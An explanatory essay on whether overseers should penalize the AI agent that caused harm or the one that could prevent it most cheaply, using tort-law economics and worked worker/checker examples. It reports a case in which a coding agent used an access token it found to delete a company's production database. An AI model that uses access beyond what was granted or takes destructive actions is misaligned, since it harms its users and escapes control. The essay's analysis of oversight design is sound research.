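# Should oversight penalize the AI agent that caused harm or the one that can cheaply prevent it?

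## Two rules for penalizing AI agents, and the terms needed to compare them

AI agents are programs in which a model plans and takes actions, such as editing files or calling other software, and developers increasingly run them in teams. When a team causes harm, an overseer (a training algorithm, a monitoring system or a person) has to decide which agent to penalize. One option is to penalize agents in proportion to the harm they caused. Another is to penalize the agent that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. This idea comes from the economics of accident law, where the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for assigning the cost of accidents this way. When the two options lead to different agents, the choice can affect how much harm the team does later and how much it spends on avoiding harm.

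### A worker and a checker

Suppose a worker agent makes a change to a database, and a checker agent reviews the change before it takes effect. A bad change that gets through does 100 units of harm. If neither agent takes any care, a bad change gets through 10% of the time. Each agent can take a precaution, meaning a step that uses resources to make harm less likely. The worker can rehearse the change on a copy of the database, and the checker can run a set of tests before approving it. Each precaution stops 80% of the bad changes that reach it.

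In Case A, the worker's precaution costs 6 units per change because copying the database is slow, while the checker's costs 1. Expected harm is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. If neither agent takes precautions, it is 10% of 100, or 10. Total cost is expected harm plus the cost of the agents' precautions, and a good rule keeps it low.

| Case A: who takes care | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
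|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Worker only | 6 | 2% | 2 | 8 |
| Checker only | 1 | 2% | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 7 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 7.4 |

The best arrangement is for the checker to test and the worker not to rehearse. Rehearsal would be worthwhile on its own, since it removes 8 units of expected harm at a cost of 6. But once the checker runs its tests, only 2 units of expected harm remain, and rehearsal would remove 1.6 of those while still costing 6.

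Case B changes a single number. The worker's precaution now costs 1 as well.

| Case B: who takes care | Cost of precautions | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Worker only | 1 | 2% | 2 | 3 |
| Checker only | 1 | 2% | 2 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Here both agents should take care, because the second precaution removes 1.6 units of expected harm for 1.

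The sum is standard in the economics of accidents. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of that field, writes it as x + y + p(x, y)h, where x and y are what two parties spend on care, p is the chance of an accident, which falls as either spends more, and h is the harm. Shavell's two parties are an injurer and a victim. Here the worker and the checker are both on the injurer's side, and the people who rely on the database can do nothing to protect themselves, but the same formula applies.

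The tables assume that the checker catches the same share of errors whether or not the worker has rehearsed the change. That assumption may not hold. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents in a team may be copies of one base model. Such copies could well share blind spots. If the checker missed exactly what the worker missed, care by both in Case B would cost 2 and leave expected harm at 2, for a total of 4, which is worse than care by one. The second precaution lowers the total in Case B only if it catches more than half of what the first let through.

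### Where the two rules part

Under the causer rule, the overseer penalizes each agent according to how much it contributed to the harm. Under the avoider rule, the overseer penalizes the cheapest avoider, the agent that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, whether or not that agent started it.

Suppose that in Case A neither agent took care and a bad change got through. Without the worker there would have been no bad change, but without the checker the same change would still have gone through. On this comparison the worker contributed everything, so the causer rule penalizes the worker. (Other comparisons, such as measuring each agent against the best it could have done, would shift part of the contribution to the checker.) The avoider rule penalizes the checker, even though it never touched the database, because it could have stopped the error for 1 unit while the worker needed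 6.

The avoider rule doesn't single out either agent in Case B, because the two precautions cost the same. Breaking the tie wouldn't solve the problem. Shavell notes that the idea of a least-cost avoider assumes that either party's care alone is enough to prevent the accident, in which case only the cheaper party should take care. Neither precaution in the example is enough alone. This doesn't matter in Case A, because the worker's rehearsal costs too much to be worth adding. In Case B, an overseer who got care from only one agent would end up with a total cost of 3, whereas care from both would bring it down to 2.4.

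An incident from April 2026 roughly resembles Case A, with a company as the checker. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes rental-management software, deleted the firm's production database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident-monitor entry with a machine-written summary, reports a 30-hour outage. The database was hosted by the cloud provider Railway, and Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The agent had found an access token on a user's machine and sent a delete command directly to Railway's programming interface. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the interface deleted data immediately. Railway later recovered the data, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the same 48-hour window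 for the interface.

The agent caused the deletion on any ordinary reading. The cheapest avoider was probably Railway, which had already built the undo feature and only needed to extend it. Another candidate is whoever chose the token, which gave access to the customer's entire account even though narrower tokens were available. Abdelwahab concedes, however, that Railway's set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. An overseer applying the avoider rule to a real incident has to estimate what prevention would have cost each party.

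### What a penalty does in training

In reinforcement learning, a model acts and receives a number as its reward, and a training algorithm then adjusts the model to make well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less likely. A penalty is a negative reward given to one agent, and it makes the behaviour that preceded it less likely in similar situations. In the example, a careless pair of agents does harm only one time in ten, so a checker that skips its tests goes unpenalized nine times out of ten. Training therefore needs many episodes to pick up the difference in average reward between skipping the tests and running them.

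Making one action less likely makes others more likely, since the probabilities have to add up to one. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that language models improved at reasoning when they were only penalized for wrong answers and never rewarded for right ones. They often improved as much as they did under strong standard algorithms, or more. The paper attributes this to probability moving to alternatives that were already plausible under the model. This implies that penalizing the checker for approving a bad change will lead it to test changes only if it was already inclined to try testing. It might instead start rejecting every change.

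That second outcome is a real risk. In the experiments in *RLNVR* (2025), a language model faced separate penalties for echoing its prompt, repetition, lack of diversity and empty responses. Together, these penalties could outweigh the positive rewards, which typically ranged from 0.1 to 0.8. The model drifted into copying simple text as the safest option, even though one of the penalties was for echoing. The researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75% to restore the balance. An overseer therefore has to tune the size of a penalty against the other rewards and can't set it from the size of the harm alone.

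A penalty also has little effect on an agent that already rarely does what is being penalized. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training with and without a penalty of 1 for invalid outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, which rarely produced invalid outputs before training, the penalty made no significant difference. For Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the penalty lowered the syntactic quality score from 0.888 to 0.750. Penalizing an already careful agent may therefore achieve little under either rule.

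A court that finds an injurer liable orders a payment to the victim, and economic models usually set that payment equal to the harm. If two injurers share the liability, their payments add up to one loss. A training penalty goes to no one, so after a loss of 100 units the overseer can penalize the worker and the checker 100 each, or one of them 5 and the other nothing, without leaving a victim overpaid or short. Even in accident law, incentives can be separated from compensation. Shavell observes that if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses, both sides would choose the right level of care, because each would face the full loss. A transfer from one to the other can't achieve this.

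Once agents are in use, penalties can be more like damages. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an agent deposit a bond before it takes on high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer verifies that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. Compensation then matters, but it is a separate question from which agent should have posted the bond.

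### Credit assignment

To penalize one agent and spare another, the overseer has to turn the team's result into a separate score for each member. Researchers call this credit assignment, and the term covers blame as well as praise. The simplest approach is to skip this step and use a shared reward, which gives every agent the team's result as its own score. In the example, the worker and the checker would receive the same penalty whenever a bad change got through and the same reward whenever the database survived.

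The weakness of shared reward grows with the size of the team and the length of the job. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveys training methods for teams of language-model agents. Some of these teams have separate planner, executor and critic roles, and the worker and checker are a simplified version of them. The largest training set-up in the survey with published details, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, ran up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. In such a run, a single warning from a critic that a plan won't work can turn failure into success, but equal credit gives that warning the same weight as routine messages between executors. Likewise, when a run causes harm, shared reward should penalize one careless approval no more than each of the hundreds of blameless steps around it.

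Tomašev and colleagues say credit assignment is hard even for a single agent. They expect it to be harder with many, because when decisions are delegated, perhaps no single agent is fully responsible. They take some reassurance from company law, which holds the firm liable as one entity rather than its individual employees. For an overseer, the equivalent is a penalty shared by all the agents. This establishes who is liable to outsiders but not whether the worker or the checker should change.

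Most credit-assignment methods estimate contribution, which is the quantity the causer rule needs. The avoider rule needs an estimate of what the agent could have done instead and how much it would have had to give up to do it. *CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026), which trains self-driving cars to merge onto a motorway among human drivers, separates two similar quantities. It defines a car's causal contribution as how its actions influence the other cars and whether that influence helps or hurts the team, and uses this to adjust the car's reward. It defines a car's causal responsibility as avoidable risk, the extra danger of what the car did compared with a safer way of driving, and uses this to decide how strongly to correct the car's behaviour. Keeping a steady speed counts as an action, so a car that failed to slow down can bear responsibility. This is close to the avoider rule but doesn't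 account for what the car would have had to give up. A car that could have avoided a risk only by losing a great deal of speed scores the same as one that could have avoided it by giving up almost nothing.

### Behaviour, fairness and diagnosis

People who argue about which agent to penalize may want different things from the penalty. One aim is to change behaviour so that the team does less harm in future, at a reasonable cost. Another is fairness. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes fairness to mean that responsibility reflects contribution, and divides responsibility using the Shapley value, which is an agent's average marginal effect over all the orders in which the team could be assembled. It is unclear what fairness to a model in training would mean. Fairness matters more if the worker and the checker belong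 to different companies and the penalty is a forfeited deposit, because a company that keeps paying for others' errors may withdraw its agent.

Diagnosis is a third aim, and it may need no penalty. An engineer investigating a failure wants to find everything that needs repair, and a test that is good enough for assigning blame can miss some of it. In one incident in *AUDITA* (2026), which describes an auditing method for agent teams, two planning agents propose the same unsafe plan to a dispatcher, which sends one command to a robot. Changing either planner alone doesn't change the incident, so a test that changes one agent at a time gives both a score of zero, and an engineer who trusted it would repair neither. If the dispatcher's command drew on both proposals, *AUDITA*'s method treats the pair as the cause and assigns each planner half.

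In Case A, these aims call for different responses. If fairness follows contribution, the penalty falls on the worker. A diagnosis should report both that the worker wrote a bad change and that the checker approved it without testing. To improve behaviour, oversight must get the checker to run its tests.

The main test of each rule is how it makes the agents behave. The harm has already happened when the overseer assigns a penalty, and in training no victim receives anything from it, so nearly all of the penalty's value lies in what the agents do afterwards. A rule succeeds in Case A if it leads the checker to test and the worker to save its effort, for a total cost of 3, and in Case B if it leads both to take care, for a total cost of 2.4. An agent has less reason to be careful if it expects its teammate to take the penalty.

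## Choosing whom to penalize: the case for the cheapest avoider and the case for the causer

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase argued against the obvious starting point of penalizing whoever caused the harm. When A harms B, he wrote, people ask how to restrain A and overlook that restraining A harms A. The Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), a chapter on Coase's article, gives the example of a town whose river serves a paper mill, kayakers and a water treatment plant. Pollution from the mill harms the river's other users, but stopping the mill harms its owners and customers. For Coase the problem is "to avoid the more serious harm", and knowing that the waste came from the mill doesn't settle which harm is more serious.

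*Causation and Forseeability*, an encyclopedia article on the economics of causation, takes the symmetry further by comparing injurer and victim to colliding particles. The harm needs both of them, so causation alone can't decide who pays, but comparing what it would have cost each to act differently can.

Coase's argument applies only partly to the worker and the checker, whose interests aren't opposed as those of his A and B are. But his point that restraint causes losses applies fully. In Case A, making the worker rehearse costs 6 units on every change, including the nine in ten that would have done no harm.

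### From reciprocity to a cheapest avoider

Calabresi made this way of thinking an aim for the law in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), where he took it "as axiomatic" that accident law mainly exists to reduce the sum of accident costs and avoidance costs (quoted in *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*). Weston (1994), in *The Metaphysics of Modern Tort Theory*, describes the fuller scheme, which has three kinds of cost. Primary costs are those that bargaining, pricing or prevention can reduce. Secondary costs are the economic disruption that accidents leave behind, which insurance can spread. Administrative costs are those of running the system. An overseer training a team has no victims to insure, so it can mostly ignore secondary costs. It still has administrative costs, since working out whom to penalize takes computing time and sometimes a person's time.

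Calabresi defined the cheapest avoider as the party whom an arbitrarily chosen person, if made to bear the cost of accidents, would gain most by bribing to behave differently. Suppose the database's owner bears the harm in Case A, an expected 10 units per change. Paying the worker 6 to rehearse would save the owner 8, a gain of 2. Paying the checker 1 to test would also save 8, a gain of 7, so the checker is the cheapest avoider. In Case B, the owner would pay both agents, for a gain of 7.6. Calabresi's definition refers to a single party, but the same reasoning applies when two should take care.

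### Weighing the costs, or choosing who weighs them

Courts already had a test for comparing costs, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under it, a party is negligent if the burden of adequate precautions was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) write this as B < PL and assume that Hand meant the cost and benefit of a little more care.

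If neither agent took care in Case A, both fail the Hand test, because each skipped a precaution that was worthwhile on its own. This result is awkward because only the checker should have acted. The worker passes, however, if it was entitled to assume that the checker would run its tests, since rehearsal isn't worth adding to them.

*A Theory of Negligence and Products Liability* (Cirace, 1992) reports that economists let a reasonable person assume that everyone else takes due care, while lawyers expect a reasonable person to know that some people don't. Cirace generally sides with the lawyers, and shows that the economists' answer assumes that everyone knows the relevant facts and standards and that everyone acts at the same time. The second assumption fails when a worker writes a change and a checker reviews it afterwards.

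Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, found another fault in the Hand test. Suppose an injurer could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. Under the traditional rule, a victim who was also negligent recovers nothing. The injurer, knowing this, may leave the precaution to the victim, and society pays $45 more than it had to. An overseer would repeat the mistake by excusing the checker because the worker could also have prevented the harm with worthwhile effort.

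Their alternative leaves the weighing of costs to one of the parties. The court asks which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and which was in the best position to act on that comparison. If these are different parties, the court has to judge whose advantage matters more. It then makes the chosen party bear the loss, without asking whether that party took enough care. From then on, that party compares the costs itself. For example, a checker that bears a loss of 100 units whenever a bad change gets through will find that testing costs 1 unit and saves 8, and the overseer doesn't need to know either number.

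This saves the overseer work when the agents know more than it does. Schäfer and Schönenberger make a similar point about strict liability: it leaves the search for the right level of care to the injurer, who is often more familiar with the activity. The advantage disappears when the overseer knows as much as the agents. Calabresi and Hirschoff themselves observe that an all-knowing safety agency could simply order the right party to take the right precaution. The overseer of a software team sometimes knows enough to do this. If a developer already knows that the checker ought to run its tests, adding a line of code that runs them before every approval is simpler than any penalty.

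The test also differs from asking who was physically able to stop the harm. In Case A, the two agents are equally able to stop a bad change, but one can do it at lower cost. Weston adds that the cheapest avoider may not be the party best able to prevent the accident, because the theory is about what accidents cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff's example is a car built to protect its occupants in a crash, which lowers the cost of crashes without preventing any. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour undo window wouldn't have stopped the PocketOS agent from sending its delete command, but it would have made the command much less damaging.

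An overseer should divide the burden of a precaution among all the accidents it prevents. For a $100 safety device that prevents ten equal accidents, Calabresi and Hirschoff would charge $10 to each. If the worker's copy of the database also guarded against other kinds of failure, 6 units would overstate the burden of rehearsal for this failure.

### The case for the causer

The legal scholar Richard Epstein rejected the cheapest-avoider approach in *A Theory of Strict Liability* (1973). If A hits B, it isn't also true that B hit A, and Epstein thought the law should build on that asymmetry. He bases liability on a few patterns of causation: A uses force on B, frightens B, compels someone else to harm B, or creates a dangerous condition that later harms B. A defendant whose conduct fits a pattern is liable unless a defence applies, and the court never compares the costs of precautions. The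 worker's bad change easily fits the last pattern. The checker's failure to test fits less well, though approving a change is arguably an act and not only an omission.

Epstein's more troubling argument is about how far liability would extend. Harel and Jacob (2002), in *An Economic Rationale for the Legal Treatment of Omissions in Tort Law*, retell an old example in which someone admiring the sunrise from a bridge sees a person fall into the water and doesn't bother to throw a rope. They quote Epstein's remark that the ordinary rules of negligence would make this bystander liable, since rescue was so easy and the harm so great. Epstein meant this as an objection to those rules. If being able to prevent harm easily is enough for liability, anyone who could have helped becomes a candidate, whereas a causal rule leaves fewer candidates. For the PocketOS deletion, the candidates would include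 Railway, whoever chose the token, and the model's developer, who could perhaps have trained the model to ask before deleting anything.

In *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law*, Epstein later defended the theory against the philosopher Stephen Perry and other critics, arguing that a rigorous idea of causation is both logically possible and workable in practice. He may well be right, but Coase's argument would survive, because the past fact that A hit B, and not the reverse, doesn't settle whose restraint would be cheapest next time. Epstein does give an overseer a reason to keep the pool of candidates small.

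Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, objects on grounds of fairness that scholars such as Calabresi have turned accident law into a device for moving costs to whoever minds them least. On Fletcher's account, a victim should recover when the defendant imposed a risk greater than, and different in kind from, any the victim imposed in return. A pilot imposes such a risk on the people under the flight path, and the usefulness of the flight doesn't matter. Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks on each other, so neither owes the other for doing so. A defendant can still be excused, for example if the danger was impossible to know about.

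Suppose again that the worker and the checker belong to different companies and that the penalty is a forfeited deposit. Under the avoider rule, every bad change the worker writes puts the checking company's deposit at risk, while the checker poses no comparable risk to the worker's company. The checking company therefore has a legitimate complaint by Fletcher's standard. The complaint is weak if the company charges for checking and set its fee knowing the rule, but strong if the rule was introduced after it set its fee.

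The economist Mario Rizzo doubts that anyone can identify the cheapest avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability*, a summary of Rizzo's *Law Amid Flux* (1980), explains that courts lack the information to fine-tune liability because technology changes, foreseeability is ambiguous and social cost has no objective measure. A rule based on commonsense causation leaves fewer issues to decide and makes outcomes easier to predict, which leads to more settlements. A later article, *Rules Versus Cost-Benefit Analysis in the Common Law*, extends the case against having judges balance costs and benefits.

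The 1972 test resolves some of this, because ranking two parties takes less information than estimating what their precautions would cost. The overseer would still make mistakes, and how much they matter depends on whether they are random. Suppose that in Case A the overseer penalizes one agent 100 after each harm but correctly picks the checker only one time in three. Testing would cost the checker 1 and save it about 2.7 in expected penalties. Rehearsing would cost the worker 6 and save it about 5.3. If the agents respond to those averages, the checker tests, the worker doesn't rehearse, and the total cost is 3. The causer rule, applied without error, puts the whole penalty on the worker, which then rehearses, for a total cost of 8. So in this example the avoider rule gives a better result than the causer rule even with a good deal of random error. If the overseer picked the wrong agent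 every time, the total cost would also be 8. With real models, random error would also make the training signal noisier.

### Why it is easier to single out the one who acted

Harel and Jacob defend something close to the causer rule on purely economic grounds. Usually only one party caused the harm, while many could have stepped in to prevent it. They quote a standard textbook on how hard it is to make a rule for cases where "fifty people might fail to rescue one". If all fifty are liable, each pays a fiftieth of the loss, and no one has much reason to step in. Penalizing the person who caused the harm concentrates the incentive on one party. Harel and Jacob argue that any principle for assigning liability should pick one party, or at most a few, a requirement they call salience.

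In Case A, suppose ten checkers could each have run the tests, and the overseer splits a penalty of 100 equally among them. A checker that tests spends 1 and reduces its expected penalty by only 0.8, so none of them tests. A single checker bearing the whole penalty would reduce its expected penalty by 8, so it would test.

Harel and Jacob assume that the total penalty is fixed, which is true of damages but not of training penalties. The overseer could penalize all ten checkers 100 each, which would again make testing worthwhile for whichever went first. But the checkers would still have to decide who goes first, unless a rule named one in advance.

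Harel and Jacob explain the exceptions to their own rule by saying that the law does hold people liable for failing to act when it can single them out in advance. Sometimes the circumstances already make one person stand out, sometimes the law chooses someone, and sometimes it encourages people to volunteer. A checker whose job is to review every change stands out as clearly as the worker that wrote it. The salience argument therefore supports penalizing the causer when many agents share responsibility for checking, but it is much weaker once a team has a designated checker.

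### What causal requirements are for

Calabresi (1975), in *Concerning Cause and the Law of Torts*, keeps a role for causation but separates three ideas that lawyers tend to confuse. An act has a causal link to a kind of harm if repeating the act would make that harm more likely. It is a but-for cause of a particular harm if the harm wouldn't have happened without it. Proximate cause is the further limit that courts use to keep liability from extending indefinitely. Calabresi argues that the causal link is indispensable for deterrence, since there is no point in charging people whose behaviour doesn't affect the risk. The but-for requirement is more of a convenience. It makes people pay for risky activities when harm occurs, but a system could charge them for the risk directly.

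The avoider rule also needs causal evidence, which narrows the disagreement, but this evidence concerns whether a precaution would lower the chance of harm. An agent whose precaution costs almost nothing but has no effect is not the cheapest avoider. The checker in Case A meets this causal test because skipping its tests raises the chance of harm from 2% to 10%, even though the bad change would still have gone through if the checker had never existed. An overseer can therefore use the causal link to decide which agents are candidates, then choose among them by cost. Limiting the candidates this way also partly addresses Epstein's worry about the length of the list.

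### The visible actor and the one in control

The numerical example above suggested that consistent mistakes are the dangerous ones, and Segal (2026) argues in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead* that AI produces consistent mistakes. When an AI system contributes to an injury, the person closest to it, often a physician, driver or loan officer, has little control over the risks that led to it, even though that person looks like the cheapest avoider because they only had to overrule the machine. Those risks come from developers, platforms and the institutions that deploy the system. Segal would concentrate liability on the "best algorithmic risk governor", the actor best placed to observe, evaluate and govern such risks at scale. Signs that an actor fits this description include control over training data, model architecture and monitoring, and a view of how risk is distributed across a population.

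Segal's argument is largely a return to Calabresi and Hirschoff's 1972 article, which Segal cites as a foundation, although the title suggests a break with Calabresi. A physician who can't see how a model fails isn't well placed to weigh its risks, and one who can't change the model isn't well placed to act on them, so the physician already fails the 1972 test. Segal objects to the shortcut of treating the last person who could have said no as the cheapest avoider. Segal adds that scale matters, because an actor that sees thousands of cases can notice a pattern that no one would find in a single accident, and can correct it everywhere at once. But Segal's markers track knowledge and control more closely than cost, and an actor with plenty of both may still find a particular harm expensive to prevent.

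Applying the criterion to a team in training is uncomfortable because the party that controls the training data and the monitoring is usually the overseer, or the developer behind it. If the checker keeps approving bad changes because its tests can't detect the flaw, it is in the physician's position. Penalizing it repeatedly will achieve very little, and someone has to write better tests instead.

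*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) approaches liability through the law and economics of delegation, and looks to an actor's ability to prevent harm. Taken alone, that is a looser standard than the 1972 test because it leaves out what prevention would cost and who is best placed to judge whether it is worthwhile. But Kolt's account of delegation shows how easily people overestimate this ability. An AI agent often knows things its user doesn't and has discretion over how to do its task. Kolt warns that monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions and operate at unprecedented speed. The PocketOS agent took only nine seconds, so a person watching it with a stop button could have prevented the deletion in theory, but hardly in practice.

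### Questions to ask of each agent

Calabresi and Hirschoff say that the choice of test should depend on which assumptions hold in practice, including assumptions about what information costs each party, whether anything keeps a party from acting on what it knows, and how far each party bears the costs placed on it. If the burden of the precaution is also considered, an overseer can ask four questions about each agent: what it knew, what it could do, how burdensome that would have been, and whether a penalty would change its behavior.

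The checker in Case A has an information advantage because it acts second. It sees the finished change and, if rehearsals leave a log, whether the worker carried one out, while the worker has to guess what the checker will do. Cirace notes that this order favours the first mover, which can leave the problem to the second by visibly taking no care. This isn't a problem in Case A, because the checker can prevent the harm with less effort than the worker. If prevention took the checker more effort, the worker could still push the job onto it by skipping its own precautions. The checker's information advantage also depends on what it sees, and if it receives only the worker's summary of the change, the worker knows more.

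A checker has the power to prevent harm only if its permissions let it block a change. If it can only leave a comment, it is again in the physician's position, however little effort its tests take.

Cost is also a reason to penalize the checker, provided that the 1 unit for its tests includes whatever the team loses when the tests reject a good change. On Cirace's analysis, more than the usual level of care is efficient when prevention is cheap and it is very uncertain who should act. If the overseer couldn't tell which agent's precaution was cheaper, this would justify penalizing both agents in something like Case B, but not in Case A, where one of the precautions is expensive.

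Accident law can usually assume that penalties change behavior, because people and companies would rather not pay. A model responds to a penalty only if something adjusts the model afterwards. If the checker is a finished model that the team rents from another company, recording a penalty in a log does not change it. The worker may then be the cheapest avoider that can still learn, and its rehearsal would reduce the total cost from 10 to 8. The overseer could reduce the total cost to 3, without any penalty, by having the surrounding software run the checker's tests automatically.

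## Predicting how agents respond: Shavell's models of accidents

Shavell's models of accidents predict how the parties will behave under a given rule. Each party knows the rule and minimizes the total of what it spends on care and what it expects to pay in penalties.

### When only one party can take care

In the simplest model, only one party can prevent the accident, so the total cost is x + p(x)h, where x is that party's spending on care and p(x)h is the expected harm. More care lowers the chance of an accident, but by less and less, and beyond some level, x*, additional care costs more than the expected harm it prevents. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) gives an example in which an accident does harm of 100.

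| Care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Moderate | 10% | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| High | 8% | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Moderate care is best. Going from moderate to high care would mean fewer accidents, but it would take 3 more units of spending to remove only 2 units of expected harm.

Under strict liability, the party pays for the harm regardless of how careful it was. Its own costs therefore equal the total cost, x + p(x)h, and it chooses moderate care. Under a negligence rule, it pays for the harm only if it took less care than the court's standard, x*. Moderate care then costs the party 3, no care costs it 15, and high care costs it 6, so it again chooses moderate care. In general, the party does best by choosing x*. More care would add to its costs without reducing its liability, which is already zero at x*. With less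 care, it would pay x + p(x)h, which is at least x* + p(x*)h and therefore more than the x* it would pay by complying.

The two rules lead to the same care, but an overseer needs more information to apply a negligence rule. Under strict liability it only has to observe the harm, while under negligence it must also work out x* and observe how much care the agent took. The standard can't cover anything the overseer can't observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For a checker, the equivalent might be how closely it reads its test results, since the overseer may be able to tell from a log that the tests ran but not whether the checker took account of a warning. Strict liability gives the checker a reason to read closely, but a negligence rule based on the log does not.

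On the other hand, a negligence rule with the right standard never penalizes a careful party. Under strict liability, a checker that ran its tests still receives a penalty whenever a bad change slips through, and each penalty makes it slightly less likely to test in future. Testing still earns more reward on average, but the checker needs more training episodes to learn this.

### When both parties can take care

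When an accident involves two parties, holding one strictly liable removes the other's reason to be careful. In Shavell's model, the injurer compensates the victim in full, so the victim takes no care. Nobody compensates the worker or the checker, but an agent that never receives a penalty is in the same position as that victim, because harm leaves it no worse off.

Suppose the overseer always penalizes the same agent 100 after each harm. In Case A, that agent takes its precaution, because either precaution costs less than the 8 units it saves in expected penalties, and the other agent does nothing. The total cost is 8 if the overseer targets the worker, which rehearses, and 3 if it targets the checker, which tests. In Case B, the targeted agent again takes care and the other doesn't. The total cost is 3 whichever agent is targeted, compared with 2.4 if both took care.

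Applying a negligence rule to both agents achieves that saving. The overseer works out which precautions are worth their cost when the other agent behaves properly. After a harm, it penalizes any agent that omitted one. In Case B, if the checker tests, the worker can rehearse at a cost of 1 or skip rehearsal and expect a penalty of 2. The checker's position is the same, so both take care and the total cost is 2.4. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. In Case A, rehearsal isn't worth adding to the tests, so the worker can't be negligent. Only the checker can be penalized, and the total cost is 3. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) observes that any negligence rule can incorporate the cheapest-avoider idea in this way, by requiring no care from the party whose precautions cost more.

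Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence also works. In law, the injurer pays for every accident unless the victim failed to take due care, in which case the victim bears the loss. In the team, the overseer would penalize the worker for every harm unless the checker had skipped its tests, in which case it would penalize the checker. The checker tests, because skipping would add more in expected penalties than the 1 unit it saves. The worker can then reduce its expected penalty from 2 to 0.4 by rehearsing. Rehearsing is worthwhile in Case B, where it takes 1 unit, but not in Case A, where it takes 6.

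| What the overseer does after a harm | Total cost, Case A | Total cost, Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizes only the worker | 8 | 3 |
| Penalizes only the checker | 3 | 3 |
| Penalizes each agent that omitted a worthwhile precaution | 3 | 2.4 |
| Penalizes the worker, or the checker if it skipped its tests | 3 | 2.4 |

The last row shows that the causer rule does much better with one exception. Penalizing the worker for everything leads to a total cost of 8 in Case A, but exempting it from penalties for harm that follows skipped tests lowers the total to 3. The overseer doesn't need to know what rehearsal costs, because the worker weighs that cost against the expected harm, as the chosen party does under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test. But the overseer does need to know that the checker ought to test. Shavell notes that under any of the rules that work for two parties, a court has to calculate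 the best level of care for at least one of them. This generally requires knowing how the chance of an accident depends on the care of both.

A large mistake in setting the standard can do less damage than a small one. Suppose the overseer wrongly requires the worker to rehearse in Case A, where rehearsal costs 6. Since the checker tests, a worker that doesn't rehearse expects a penalty of only 2, so it ignores the requirement and the total cost remains 3. If rehearsal cost 1.8 instead, the worker would comply to avoid the expected penalty of 2, although rehearsing would prevent only 1.6 units of harm. In Shavell's general model, too, parties meet a standard that is slightly too high and ignore one that is far too high.

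Errors in observing care, by contrast, lead careful parties to take too much care. Suppose the overseer's log misses one test run in four. A checker that tests in Case A then expects 0.5 in undeserved penalties. If it could guarantee that a test was recorded by filing a redundant report at a cost of 0.2, it would file one every time, even though the reports would prevent no harm.

### Activity levels

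A party can also reduce accidents by doing the risky thing less often. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, separates this choice, the activity level, from the choice of care. Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that careful driving still causes. The driver therefore has no reason to count those accidents when deciding whether to make a trip, and drives too much. Under strict liability, the driver pays for them and makes only the trips that are worth their full cost. In symbols, a driver under negligence keeps adding trips until the benefit of one more falls to x*, but should stop when it falls to x* + p(x*)h.

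The same thing can happen with the worker in Case A. If the overseer uses the negligence rule, the checker tests and the worker rightly doesn't rehearse. The team then loses 3 units on each task, 1 from the tests and 2 from the residual loss, which is the harm that still occurs when everyone has taken proper care. If the worker gains 1.5 from each task and bears none of the residual loss, it accepts every task it can, and the team takes a net loss of 1.5 each time. If the worker bears the residual loss of 2, it declines the tasks because the loss exceeds its gain.

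Even then, the worker's decision leaves out the cost of testing, which the checker bears. The worker would accept a task worth 2.5, although the task costs the team 3. To correct this, the overseer would have to charge the worker 1 unit for each change it submits, whether or not harm follows.

Courts could in principle include the activity level in the standard of care. According to Shavell, they usually don't because they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how far a pedestrian ought to walk. An overseer can easily count an agent's tasks, but it may have almost as much trouble as a court in judging which were worth doing. Under a negligence rule, parties will also tend to neglect anything else the standard omits. Shavell's example is a firm's research into safety technology.

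A demanding standard of care can partly substitute for limiting how much people engage in an activity, because more burdensome care makes the activity less attractive. Shavell adds that a court may want to demand more of clumsy injurers than would otherwise be sensible, so that some of them give up the activity. An overseer could likewise hold a weak model to a standard that only a better model can meet easily, which would give the weak model an incentive not to take on the task.

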